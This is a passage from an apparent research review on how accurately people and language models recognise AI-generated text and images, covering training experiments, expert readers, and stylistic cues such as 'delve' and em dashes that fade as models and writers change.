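Readers no more skilled than Lancaster's can reach 70% accuracy in an experiment that uses pairs. Lancaster's d′ is a little higher than that of the Americans in Guess and colleagues' study who judged headlines without tips. Untrained readers are therefore about as good at spotting machine-written hotel reviews as at spotting false headlines, though they seem to be worse with most other machine text.

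Prior warning may matter more than any of this. Kober and colleagues' participants were right 85% of the time when they knew their partner might be a chatbot, but 52% when nobody had told them. The study had only 21 participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is plausible because people with no reason to question authorship won't look for signs of it. Nearly every experiment described here told people in advance that some of the texts were AI-generated.

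In everyday reading, people are not usually told that a text may be machine-written. Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an apology by email. One group was told nothing about the source, while others were told that it was human, AI or possibly either. The title suggests that most people in the uninformed group did not suspect AI. Laboratory detection rates therefore probably overstate how often readers recognize machine-written messages they come across by chance.

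### Suspicion outside the laboratory

Some readers suspect AI writing without being prompted, and say so in public. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as alleging that AI had written the book, but on a closer reading two of those made no such claim.

Thirteen of the 38 reviews that suspected AI authorship were of books about generative AI. In that category, 35% of the critical reviews raised the suspicion, compared with no more than 6% in any other. All 13 were about three titles, so the high rate reflects those books more than their subject. One of them, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, kept an average of 4.1 stars even though half of its sampled critical reviews alleged AI authorship.

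Of the 36 genuine accusations that reviewers made, eight relied mainly on prose style, seven on shallow content and four on poor writing. Another seven came with no evidence. Only seven were based mainly on something more concrete, with four relying on visible AI output, such as strange pictures in a gardening colouring book, and three on an author who did not seem to exist. Looking up an author is a source check and can give a much clearer answer than judging prose style, though a real author using a pen name would also leave few traces.

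Two accusations were certainly wrong, because the books came out years before ChatGPT existed. A reviewer in 2024 complained that most of a 2018 book was AI-generated, and another in 2025 said that a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT. Dibia thinks "AI-generated" has become a general complaint about formulaic writing. Reviewers also made this complaint about guides to computer-security exams, which are formulaic because they have to follow the published exam objectives.

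Nobody knows who or what wrote most of the other books, so the reviews cannot be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The reviews are also not typical of readers, because Dibia took the critical ones that other customers had voted most helpful. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers, but they may really contain more machine-written text.

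The laboratory figures suggest that a reader's judgment of style is weak evidence that a text is machine-written. A reader who is right 59% of the time on both human and machine-written texts flags 59% of the machine-written ones and 41% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If one book in ten is machine-written, this reader's suspicion raises the probability that a particular book is machine-written from 10% to about 14%. With Lancaster's 65% accuracy, it would rise to 17%, so in either case an author accused on style alone would still most likely be innocent.

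People in different settings disagree about what machine writing sounds like. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had tagged a page as AI-generated between October 2024 and September 2026. About half of the tags came with a reason. They also surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont about what makes writing seem AI-generated. The students named neutrality and a lack of emotion, while the Wikipedia editors named enthusiasm and a promotional tone.

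Morgenstern and colleagues attribute the contradiction to setting. People become suspicious when writing does not fit what they expect in a particular place, and they expect very different writing in an encyclopedia than in a classmate's message. The researchers did not check who had written the pages. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the reasons partly reflect those editors' habits.

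Both groups could still be right about the text they usually read. A cue's likelihood ratio depends on how often people in that setting produce it. Wikipedia asks its contributors to write neutrally, so enthusiasm should be rare in good human-written articles, and chatbot text praising a small town's "rich heritage" will stand out. Students often write to each other enthusiastically, so flat prose may be the better sign among them. A checklist that treated a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing would lead Wikipedia editors to suspect articles that follow the site's rules.

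## Lists, examples, feedback and practice as ways to teach the signs of AI content

Untrained readers are bad at recognizing machine-written text, partly because they look for the wrong signs, so researchers have tried to teach them better ones. They have used written lists, worked examples, practice, and giving the correct answer after each guess. The easiest option would be to reuse existing fake-news checklists, and one experiment has tested that almost directly.

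### Fake-news tips against tips about AI images

Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, gave 1,012 people in the United States one of two lists of tips, or no list. The general list had three tips adapted from Facebook's: be sceptical, notice how the information makes you feel, and check whether images are authentic. The other list had tips for spotting AI-generated pictures: look for strange details such as hands with more than five fingers, garbled writing on signs or clothes, and a sharp foreground against a blurry background. Both lists were just under 200 words long and had a picture for each tip.

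Everyone who read a list, and the group without one, then rated 40 headlines from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Half were true headlines with real photographs, and the other half were false headlines with AI-generated images.

| | No tips | General tips | AI-image tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief in false headlines | 4.35 | 3.84 | 3.62 |
| Average belief in true headlines | 4.90 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
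| Median discernment (d′) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Median time per headline | 10.3 s | 10.5 s | 12.3 s |

The general tips lowered belief in false headlines by 0.51 points and in true ones by 0.48. Readers became more suspicious of both, and the small rise in d′ was not statistically significant. The AI-image tips lowered belief in true headlines by a similar 0.50 points, but belief in false ones fell by 0.73. About two-thirds of their effect on false headlines therefore came from general doubt, and the rest came from skill at telling true from false. The gain in d′ was statistically significant but small. With an ideal cut-off, a d′ of 0.25 gives 55% accuracy and a d′ of 0.40 gives 58%.

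This is evidence against transfer, but only for a weak version of the fake-news list. The shortened list left out the advice to look for other reports of the same story, which is included in the full Facebook list that improved Americans' discernment in Guess and colleagues' study.

Only half of the AI-generated images had any of the three flaws listed in the AI-image tips, so even a reader who applied the tips perfectly could not have used them to identify the rest. One of those flaws, a blurry background, is also common in ordinary portrait photography. People given these tips spent about two seconds longer on each headline, so some of the benefit may have come just from looking more carefully.

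In this test, every false story had an AI-generated picture and every true story had a real one. Outside the experiment, a newsroom may illustrate an accurate story with a generated image, and a hoaxer may use a real photograph from a different event. A reader who has learned to treat strange fingers as a sign of a false headline would misjudge both stories.

Guo and colleagues also asked the people who had read the AI-image tips one question about each tip. Those who remembered more tended to have a higher d′ (r = 0.24), and memory accounted for about 6% of the variation in d′. The researchers suggest making tips more memorable, for example with rhymes, but caution that people who remember tips well may also be better readers in general. The study did not test the other group's memory of the general tips.

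### Three short trainings for machine-written text

The classic experiment on teaching people to recognise machine-written text predates ChatGPT. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge stories, local news articles and recipes. Each person read five texts of at least 100 words and rated each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Without training, people were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written texts came from GPT-2, and 49.9% when they came from the newer GPT-3.

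Their comments help explain why. Readers mentioned the form of a text, especially its spelling and grammar, nearly twice as often as its meaning, although GPT-3 rarely made mistakes of form. Many also underestimated what a program could write; one judged a text to be human-written because "it talked about love which robots know nothing about".

Clark and colleagues then tried three trainings on 1,170 new people, all of them judging human and GPT-3 texts:

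- **Instructions.** A short list recommended watching for repetition and for inaccurate or contradictory statements. It warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- **Examples.** People judged three practice texts. After each guess they saw the right answer and a short explanation, such as that a story was repetitive and went nowhere.
- **Comparison.** People saw each practice text beside one from the opposite source with the same opening, guessed which was the machine's, and then got the same explanations.

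| Training | Accuracy | Stories | News | Recipes | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant gain (d = 0.25), and that gain was not significant for any single type of text. It was largest for stories, perhaps because the examples showed people that a machine can write fiction.

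Training with examples seems to have improved people's skill, not just made them more suspicious. The published averages imply that people trained this way flagged about 50% of the machine texts, compared with 36% for untrained people, while wrongly flagging about 39% of the human texts instead of 35%. That raises d′ from roughly zero to 0.27. The share of comments about a text's meaning also doubled, from 25% to 50%. But confidence rose more than accuracy, with the share of "definitely" answers up about 14 percentage points and accuracy up five.

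The comparison training took the most reading and did no better than the examples, perhaps because people practised on pairs but took the test on single texts. A reader comparing two texts only has to notice which is more repetitive, but a reader judging a single text has to know how much repetition is normal.

Clark and colleagues designed the trainings to be short and inexpensive, with only three practice texts. Their result shows that a minute or two of teaching did little to help people recognize GPT-3's writing, but it doesn't show what longer practice could do.

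### Answers after every guess

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave people more practice and no explanation. They had GPT-4o continue Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs, in the same style. They then took a passage of about 100 words from each machine continuation and another from the real one. Each of 254 native speakers saw 17 pairs, chosen at random from 672, and picked the human-written passage in each. A randomly chosen group learned the right answer after every pair, while the others saw their results only at the end.

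The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%. With the earlier conversion from pairs to single texts, these figures become about 61% and 54%.

The feedback group also improved during the task, while the other group did not. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. If that rate was steady, accuracy climbed from about 53% at the start to about 75% at the end. Both figures are rough because scores varied a lot from one pair to the next, but the group's overall average probably understates how well people were doing by the end.

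Much of what participants had to learn concerned readability. Before guessing, they said which passage was easier to read, and in about 70% of pairs they chose the machine's. Yet they tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one, and feedback weakened this assumption without removing it. Always choosing the easier passage as human would have been right in only about 30% of pairs, while always choosing the harder one would have been right in about 70%, which is better than the feedback group's average.

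Readers without feedback were least accurate when they felt most sure, and at the top of the seven-point confidence scale they were right less than half the time. With feedback, the most confident answers were usually correct, though the overall link between confidence and accuracy fell just short of statistical significance. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, so feedback seems to have shifted confidence toward correct answers rather than lowering it overall. This may matter more than ten points of accuracy to a teacher who suspects a student of using a chatbot, since a teacher who feels certain is more likely to make an accusation.

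People who often used language models did no better than others in either group. Most participants were students or recent graduates, and the average age was 24. All of the machine text came from GPT-4o with one prompt, so participants may have learned to recognise only that model's Czech.

Feedback made almost no difference in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments with online profiles, where even the best signs would have allowed only about 59% accuracy. A sign that weak is wrong about 41% of the time, so readers will struggle to notice that it works at all. GPT-4o's smooth prose was a much more consistent sign.

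Feedback was not enough in a guessing game either. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had students on an artificial intelligence course read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human writing, and in most, a language model, usually GPT-2, took over at some point. The students had to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earned five points for an exact answer, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early.

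Players found the exact point where the machine text began 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points a round, compared with 10% and 1.31 points for random guessing. The highest possible score is a misleading standard here, because players averaged only 2.75 even when the text switched to an unrelated news article instead, which should have been easy to spot.

After each round, the game showed all players who had written each sentence. But the students came from two sections of the course, which got different instructions and earned credit differently. One section got basic instructions and the same course credit whatever the students scored, and it did not improve with practice (the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.06). The section that did improve (0.42) got a detailed guide with a list of typical errors, annotated examples and common pitfalls, along with credit that depended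 on points.

The experiment can't separate the guide's effect from the incentive's, because the same students had both. In the exit survey, reading the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, but keen students are more likely to read a guide. Chris Callison-Burch, who led the study, says in Penn Engineering's news article *Real or Fake Text?* that people can learn to recognize the errors "given enough examples and explicit instruction".

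Players also chose a reason for each verdict. Those who blamed grammar averaged 1.78 points, the lowest of any reason. Those who pointed to a breach of common sense, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction averaged just over 2.5. GPT-2 often made these errors because it lost track of its subject. Recipes were the easiest texts, since a reader can check each step against the ingredients and notice, for example, that cream was never listed. Unlike Clark and colleagues' readers, the players used the reliable reasons most, perhaps because they picked from a menu, which could have worked as a checklist.

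Practice also tires people, so a long session may undo some of its benefit. Loth and colleagues found that performance declined after about 30 items, though they gave no training.

### What frequent users notice

The people who have scored best at spotting machine-written text were not trained by researchers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, five freelancers who regularly edited or wrote with language models judged 300 articles, half of them machine-written, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. Four other people, who never used language models or did not use them for writing, flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human-written ones in the opening round, which is close to guessing.

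The researchers made the task harder each round. They began with plain output from GPT-4o, moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then had GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles sentence by sentence. The last two rounds used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, first with an ordinary prompt and then with instructions to avoid known signs of AI. The only wrong verdict was on an article from the first o1-pro round.

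Five people is a small group, and the researchers chose them for being good at the task. One had done almost perfectly in a pilot study. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar experience and tested them on five articles that most pilot participants had got wrong. Five of the ten passed, and four of those then judged at least 54 of the first 60 articles correctly. This was a sensible way to find the upper limit of human ability, which was the researchers' aim. But six of the ten experienced users did not qualify, so frequent use alone does not make someone an expert.

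The other 240 articles are the fairer test because the first 60 helped to select the experts. The majority vote was wrong on only one of those 240 too, while the experts individually averaged about 90%. A vote is more accurate than its members when they make different mistakes, and these five looked for different signs. For example, only one noticed the names in machine-written articles. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

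The experts explained every verdict. The table gives the most common subjects of those explanations, including the explanations of wrong answers.

| Subject | Share of explanations | What experts associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overused words such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and lists of exactly three things |
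| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Hardly any errors |
| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Formal speech, with every speaker sounding alike |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |

They also noticed cheerful conclusions that sum everything up, and synonyms such as "notes" and "explains" where a journalist would repeat "says". People without this experience often had the signs backwards. They treated any unusual word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought correct grammar was more likely to come from a person.

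### Whether a written list can pass the skill on

The researchers paid each expert $45 to write down the signs they looked for, and combined the answers into a guidebook. They tested it on language models, not people. Without the guidebook, GPT-4o flagged 71.3% of the machine-written articles and 6.7% of the human-written ones. With it, GPT-4o flagged 76.0% and 8.7%. Its d′, which measures how well it told the two apart, was about 2.1 both times, so the guidebook made it more likely to flag any article but no more accurate at distinguishing them. With o1, another OpenAI model, the guidebook reduced both hits and false alarms. People might use the list differently, but these tests provide no evidence that it would help them much.

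Besides "tapestry" and "delve", the vocabulary section contains "health", "life", "community", "support" and "such as", and almost any newspaper article will include some of these words. An experienced editor knows roughly how many are too many, but the list gives no threshold, a fault it shares with the LeSiE checklist for fake news. Even the experts sometimes relied on vocabulary too much. When they wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned word choice, typically because the journalist had used a word like "crucial".

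In the last round, the researchers gave o1-pro the guidebook of signs the experts had written down and told it to write articles without any of them. The experts' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles. The experts may know more than they can put into words, or the model may have failed to avoid the signs. Both probably played a part. The model used fewer stock words, but it gave people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than journalists do, which the experts noticed.

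One expert, who had caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds, did much worse with o1-pro because of a single bad rule. The expert treated contractions and slang as evidence of a human author, but o1-pro used both. The expert caught 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the ones written to evade detection.

A list can still teach particular facts. Four of the experts could have learned about Emily and Sarah in one sentence, and a beginner could learn just as quickly that clean grammar is no evidence of a human author. But a list does not give readers a sense of how often each sign occurs in ordinary writing. The experts probably got that from their work. An editor who corrects ChatGPT's drafts all day knows where each text came from, and so sees hundreds of labelled examples.

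That would also explain why frequency of use made no difference among Milička and colleagues' participants. One of the people who did badly on the articles used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and operations and did not use them for writing. People who just ask chatbots questions have little reason to study their prose.

### Training people to recognise AI-made pictures

Generated images are a useful comparison because they can contain physical mistakes that no photograph would. Even so, several earlier studies reviewed in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found that untrained people tend to do little better than guessing on high-quality fake faces.

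Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) tested written lists of cues in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*. They showed 280 people 20 portraits each, drawn from 50 photographs and 50 faces generated by StyleGAN2, an older image generator. Three groups got some form of help and a fourth got none. Overall accuracy was 62%, and none of the three forms of help improved it significantly. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, describe the help as text-only checklists of visual cues, without example pictures or feedback.

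With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of five points, which is as much as Clark and colleagues' best training achieved. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 85% across images, but people were about equally confident whichever image they saw. Most people misjudged the hardest faces without feeling any more doubt than usual, so advice to look more closely when unsure would not have helped them.

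Showing people what to look for has worked better, though it has sometimes made them worse at recognizing real faces. Kamali and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues tried two trainings in 2025, one on visible flaws and one on how programs generate faces. Accuracy on fake faces rose by nearly 20 percentage points, but accuracy on real faces fell by five. If half of the faces are fake, overall accuracy rises by about seven points. If only one face in twenty is fake, it falls by nearly four points, because the extra mistakes on real faces outnumber the extra fakes caught.

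Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared ways of teaching people to spot fake images in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They divided 1,200 Americans among a control group and five trainings: a written description of common flaws, the same description with example images, a game of finding the flaws, practice with feedback but no advice, and an explanation of how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 images. The trainings improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real images. According to Kamali and colleagues, pointing out the kinds of flaws image generators produce worked best.

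So pointing out flaws reduced accuracy on real pictures in one experiment but not in the other. The type of flaw may explain the difference. A hand with six fingers almost never appears in a photograph, so a reader who looks for one will catch some fakes and raise few false alarms. Unusually smooth skin and slightly odd expressions are common in real portraits, so looking for them will raise more. Guo and colleagues' tips also mentioned extra fingers and still lowered belief in true headlines, but their participants were judging whether a story was true. After reading a warning about fake pictures, they may have doubted the story even when its photograph looked ordinary.

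The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes the university's training for spotting "hyper-realistic" AI faces, which people judge to be real more often than they do actual photographs. Before training, people score below chance because they take well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces as human and memorable ones as artificial, when the reverse is true.

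The DISCERN-AI course lasts 15 to 20 minutes. It begins with these reversed signs, then teaches some that people overlook, such as a very polished, high-quality image. It ends with supposed warning signs that are useless, including smooth skin and smiling. In tests with more than 600 people, trainees improved from below chance to above it, catching more fakes and raising fewer false alarms. The training still worked in a surprise test 20 days later.

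The announcement doesn't include how far above chance they scored. Computer models trained on the same signs reached 94%, which suggests the signs are strong but people have trouble judging or combining them. Unlike a program, which can measure small differences in proportion, a person has to judge by eye whether a face is unusually regular.

### Which ingredient does the work

Sorting the experiments by what each training contained makes it easier to see what helps. The table includes only those that show this clearly.

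| Training | Written signs | Worked examples | Answers after guesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, instructions | Yes | No | No | 50% to 52%, not significant |
| Bray and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No significant gain |
| Guo and colleagues, AI-image tips | Yes | Yes | No | d′ 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Clark and colleagues, examples | Yes | Yes | Yes, three | 50% to 55% |
| Jakesch and colleagues | No | No | Yes | 50.3% to 51.2%, not significant |
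| Dugan and colleagues, flat credit | No | No | Yes | No improvement with practice |
| Milička and colleagues | No | No | Yes | 55.4% to 65.1% |
| Dugan and colleagues, guide and score-based credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Improvement with practice |

A written list on its own has the weakest results. Examples with an explanation of what to notice helped every time, but the gains were small when training lasted only a few minutes. Giving people only the correct answers helped in one of three experiments, and the gain in that experiment was the largest in the table.

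That experiment seems to have been different because its readers started with a strong sign, readability, and used it backwards. Southampton's trainees were in the same position. Correcting a reversed sign removes errors and also gives the reader something that works. Clark and colleagues' instructions also corrected a mistake, since they told people not to rely on grammar and style, but for GPT-3 those signs were mostly uninformative. A reader who stops using a useless sign is no better off until a useful one replaces it, and looking for repetition takes practice.

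If this explanation is right, a list should work well when it reverses a specific false belief about a strong sign. "The smoother text is probably the machine's" would have been a good rule for the Czech passages. But it is hard to know which belief to reverse, because that depends on the material and on what readers already think. With labelled examples, nobody has to know this in advance, because readers can discover their own mistakes. The examples are therefore probably what helps most, while the list tells people where to look. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments differ in material, length and motivation. Geissler and colleagues, who kept the material constant, found that for pictures, pointing out the flaws worked better than feedback alone. That may be because an extra finger is easy to recognise once someone has mentioned it, whereas readers have to see many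 texts to know when prose is too smooth.

Mere exposure to AI content ranks last among these teaching methods, since people in the Czech study who used language models more often were no better at recognizing machine-written text. Exposure seems to teach only people who know which texts a machine wrote and have a reason to care how those texts read.

The clearest evidence on how long the effects of teaching last comes from work on faces, where the Southampton trainees kept some benefit for 20 days. None of the text experiments described here retested people after the session or course ended.

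## What happens to a cue when the models and the writers change

Most of the training experiments tested people on text from the same generator they had practised on. Outside the laboratory, readers meet new models every few months, so a cue can stop working even for someone who remembers it. A cue's likelihood ratio depends on how often the cue appears in machine-written text and how often it appears in human text, and both frequencies can change.

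Suppose a stock phrase appears in 30% of machine-written texts and 5% of human ones, a ratio of 6. If a reader starts with even odds, finding the phrase raises the chance of machine authorship to 86%. If two years later the phrase appears in 8% of machine texts and 6% of human ones, the ratio is 1.3 and finding the phrase raises the chance only to 57%, which is almost no evidence for accusing someone of using AI.

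The machine figure can fall for three reasons. A better model may stop making the error behind the cue, which is probably why Clark and colleagues' untrained readers did worse with GPT-3 than with GPT-2. A developer may tone down a habit that has become notorious. Users may also ask for a different style or edit the habit out. The human figure can rise if people pick up phrases from the machine text they read. In the example, the fall in machine use accounts for most of the drop in the ratio, which would have reached 1.6 even if human use had stayed at 5%. But when a phrase is rare among people, a small rise in human use also matters, since going from 5% to 10% halves the ratio.

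Researchers can seldom measure these two figures in real documents, because nobody knows which ones a model helped to write. They can only count how many documents contain the phrase:

overall share = p × m + (1 − p) × h

Here p is the proportion of documents written with a model's help, m is how often the phrase appears in those documents, and h is how often it appears in the rest. If the overall share of documents containing the phrase falls, people may be using models less (lower p), or models may be producing the phrase less often and their users avoiding it (lower m). If the share rises, more people may be using models (higher p), or people may be adopting the phrase in their own writing (higher h). Most of the evidence on fading cues has this ambiguity.

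### Words that became notorious

"Delve" is the best-known example. Geng and Trotta's *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) is an early study of a million abstracts from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal publishes them. The frequency of some general words in the abstracts began to climb steeply in early 2023, while "is" and "are", which had been stable until then, became rarer.

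In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked word use through December 2024. The use of "delve", "intricate" and similar words rose until early 2024 and began to fall in April. Other researchers had published papers in March and April naming words that ChatGPT overused, including "intricate", "meticulous", "pivotal" and "realm". The use of "significant" and "additionally", however, kept rising. Geng and Trotta had named "significant" in their own April 2024 paper, but fewer researchers cited it, and the word is too common to make anyone suspicious.

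They conclude that authors began to avoid the notorious words while continuing to use the models. Another group had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May, after the fall had started. Revisions weaken this argument from timing, because the dataset replaces an abstract whenever its author revises it, so an abstract dated March 2024 may contain wording chosen months later. The continued rise of "significant" doesn't settle the cause either, since a new model could use "delve" less and "significant" more.

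Words also go in and out of fashion for reasons unrelated to AI. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) checked for this by sampling 3,000 computer science abstracts a month from 2013 to 2025 and dividing the period into nine overlapping three-year windows. For each window, the researchers had a language model label the 100 words whose frequency had changed most as style or topic words. Far more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier window, while topic words changed much less. Ordinary fashion is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the researchers say they can't tell whether users avoided the words or newer models produced fewer of them.

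The fall of a cue doesn't mean that fewer people are using models. Jagadeesan and colleagues show why with a mathematical model of a writer who decides how much work to give to a language model and how much to clean up afterwards. The writer maximises

quality − penalty if flagged − cost of own work − cost of cleaning up

A checker flags any text that scores above a threshold on one feature, such as the number of "delves". It can be proved that introducing the checker never increases this feature but can increase use of the language model. A writer whose own prose contains enough of the flagged words to exceed the threshold has to clean up whatever she submits, so the model's stock phrases are no longer a reason to avoid it, and she may hand over more of the work. The result assumes that writers know the exact threshold, which real writers don't.

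*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) examined the full text of biomedical papers and found that words such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal" appeared together in the same paper much more often in 2024 than in 2022. That is what one would expect if models had helped write some of the papers and not others. The words would cluster less if scientists in general were each picking up an occasional new word, although an author who reads a lot of chatbot prose could pick up several at once.

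### The em dash

The em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, became notorious later than "delve". For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked language models from five companies for thousand-word essays on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. A reader who relied on the dash would miss all the Llama essays and suspect at least one of the human writers.

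Developers' choices seem to explain much of the difference. The basic version of one small Llama model used 0.5 dashes per 1,000 words, and the version Meta trained further to follow instructions used none. Freeburg also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged adjusting how often ChatGPT used the dash in response to users' preferences. This shows that a company can change such a habit, but not that OpenAI cut back on the dash because it had become a giveaway.

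The em dash has become more common in scientific writing. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, counted em dashes in the Discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a site for medical papers that journals have not yet reviewed. In each year from 2020 to 2023, about 4% of these sections contained at least one. The share rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025, and was 20.9% in the first four months of 2026. Dash use hardly changed in the acknowledgements, which few authors would ask a chatbot to polish, so a change in the website's software is an unlikely cause.

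Press releases from members of the US Congress show a similar rise. Czuma (2026) found in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* that about 13% of releases from 2021 to 2023 contained an unspaced em dash in their prose, compared with 24.8% in 2025. About three-quarters of the 262 offices with enough releases from both before and after ChatGPT's arrival increased their use, so new offices don't account for the whole rise. Czuma calls the result exploratory because the data failed one of the quality checks set in advance. Staff turnover after the 2024 election may also have contributed.

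Neither study can separate people who adopted the dash themselves from people who had a model's help. In 2025, 32.1% of medical papers that disclosed using AI to prepare the manuscript contained a dash, compared with 19.9% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The ratio rises to 7.6 if the comparison is instead with papers from before ChatGPT, 4.2% of which contained a dash. (Both ratios are new calculations from the published figures.) If many authors used AI without saying so, the first ratio understates how well a dash indicates AI use. If authors have taken up the dash themselves, it has lost most of its value as a cue.

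Papers whose authors explicitly denied using AI might have settled this, but Czuma found only 57 of them in 2025. Of these, 24.6% contained a dash, far above the old 4%, which would point to adoption by human writers if the denials were honest. About a fifth of the disclosures that the software identified were false positives. Even among the papers it identified as disclosing AI use, two-thirds had no dash, so the absence of a dash is very weak evidence that a paper was written without AI.

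### Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing"

Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain the best-known public list of these habits, "Signs of AI writing". It grew out of a clean-up project started in late 2023, and it illustrates each sign with text from real articles and drafts. The signs include exaggerated claims about a subject's importance, promotional adjectives, formulaic groups of three, leftover chatbot formatting and overused words. Because volunteers can revise the page at any time, it can keep up with new models better than a printed checklist. For instance, editors have noted in the vocabulary section that "delve" became much rarer in chatbot output during 2025.

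The page warns that these signs are not proof, because models learned to write from human text, including Wikipedia articles. It also warns against treating the signs as the problem itself. An editor who deletes the promotional adjectives from a chatbot's article may leave its unsupported claims and invented references in place. The article will then be harder to recognise as machine-written.

Wikipedia's deletion rules rely on stronger evidence than style. In August 2025 the English-language edition began to allow fast deletion of pages that a model had apparently written and nobody had reviewed. The main grounds are a leftover remark from the chatbot to its user and references that don't exist or make no sense. A human author would hardly ever leave a chatbot's remark in an article, so it is very strong evidence of machine writing, but anyone who reads the draft once can remove it. Looking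 up a reference checks the source, so it still exposes an invented book when the writing style changes. In March 2026 the site banned editors from using models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit their own text or to translate.

### Writers who expect a check

Writers can also use a public list of signs to learn what to leave out. That may not be enough to escape detection, since the five expert readers described earlier still recognised articles written by a model to avoid the signs they had named.

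Untrained readers might be easier to fool. *Can Humans Detect AI?* tested whether people write differently just because they expect their work to be checked for AI. Its author, Daniel Tabach, had 21 people write opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse the result. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned one, and chose the piece they thought a human had written. The judges didn't know that both writers had access to a chatbot.

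The judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time. Warned writers spent nearly two minutes longer on each piece, but most people in both groups pasted in the chatbot's text almost unchanged. The two groups' pieces did not differ noticeably in vocabulary, sentence length, pronouns or contractions. Tabach suggests that the judges noticed something other than these features.

One writer may account for much of the result. This person responded to the warning by writing without the chatbot, and judges seem to have noticed, choosing the writer's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without those pieces, the figure for warned writers falls to 52.1%. If the two pieces appeared in a proportional share of the pairs, guessing would produce a gap at least as large as the remaining one about 7% of the time (calculated for this report). Even that figure assumes the judges' choices were independent,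 although they concern only 41 pieces by 21 people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a warning makes chatbot-assisted writing look more human.

### Fifteen models as writers and judges

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (September 2026) is the most direct test of whether newer models are harder to recognise. It used 15 language models as both writers and judges. Two dated from 2023 or early 2024, five from 2024–25 and eight from 2026. The researchers took 1,000 human texts from a public dataset and had each model write 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words, to matching prompts. They required continuous prose so that headings and bullet points could not reveal which texts were machine-written. Each model then labelled all 16,000 texts as human or machine and explained its verdicts, which produced 233,428 usable judgements.

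| Judges | Missed texts by 2023–early 2024 models | Missed texts by 2024–25 models | Missed texts by 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 models | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 models | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 models | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The newest writers were the hardest to identify for every judge group except the oldest, which could barely tell human and machine text apart. The 2026 judges missed about twice as many texts by 2026 models as by earlier ones. But judges improved much more than writers did, with average accuracy rising from 52.0% for the oldest judges to 93.7% for the newest.

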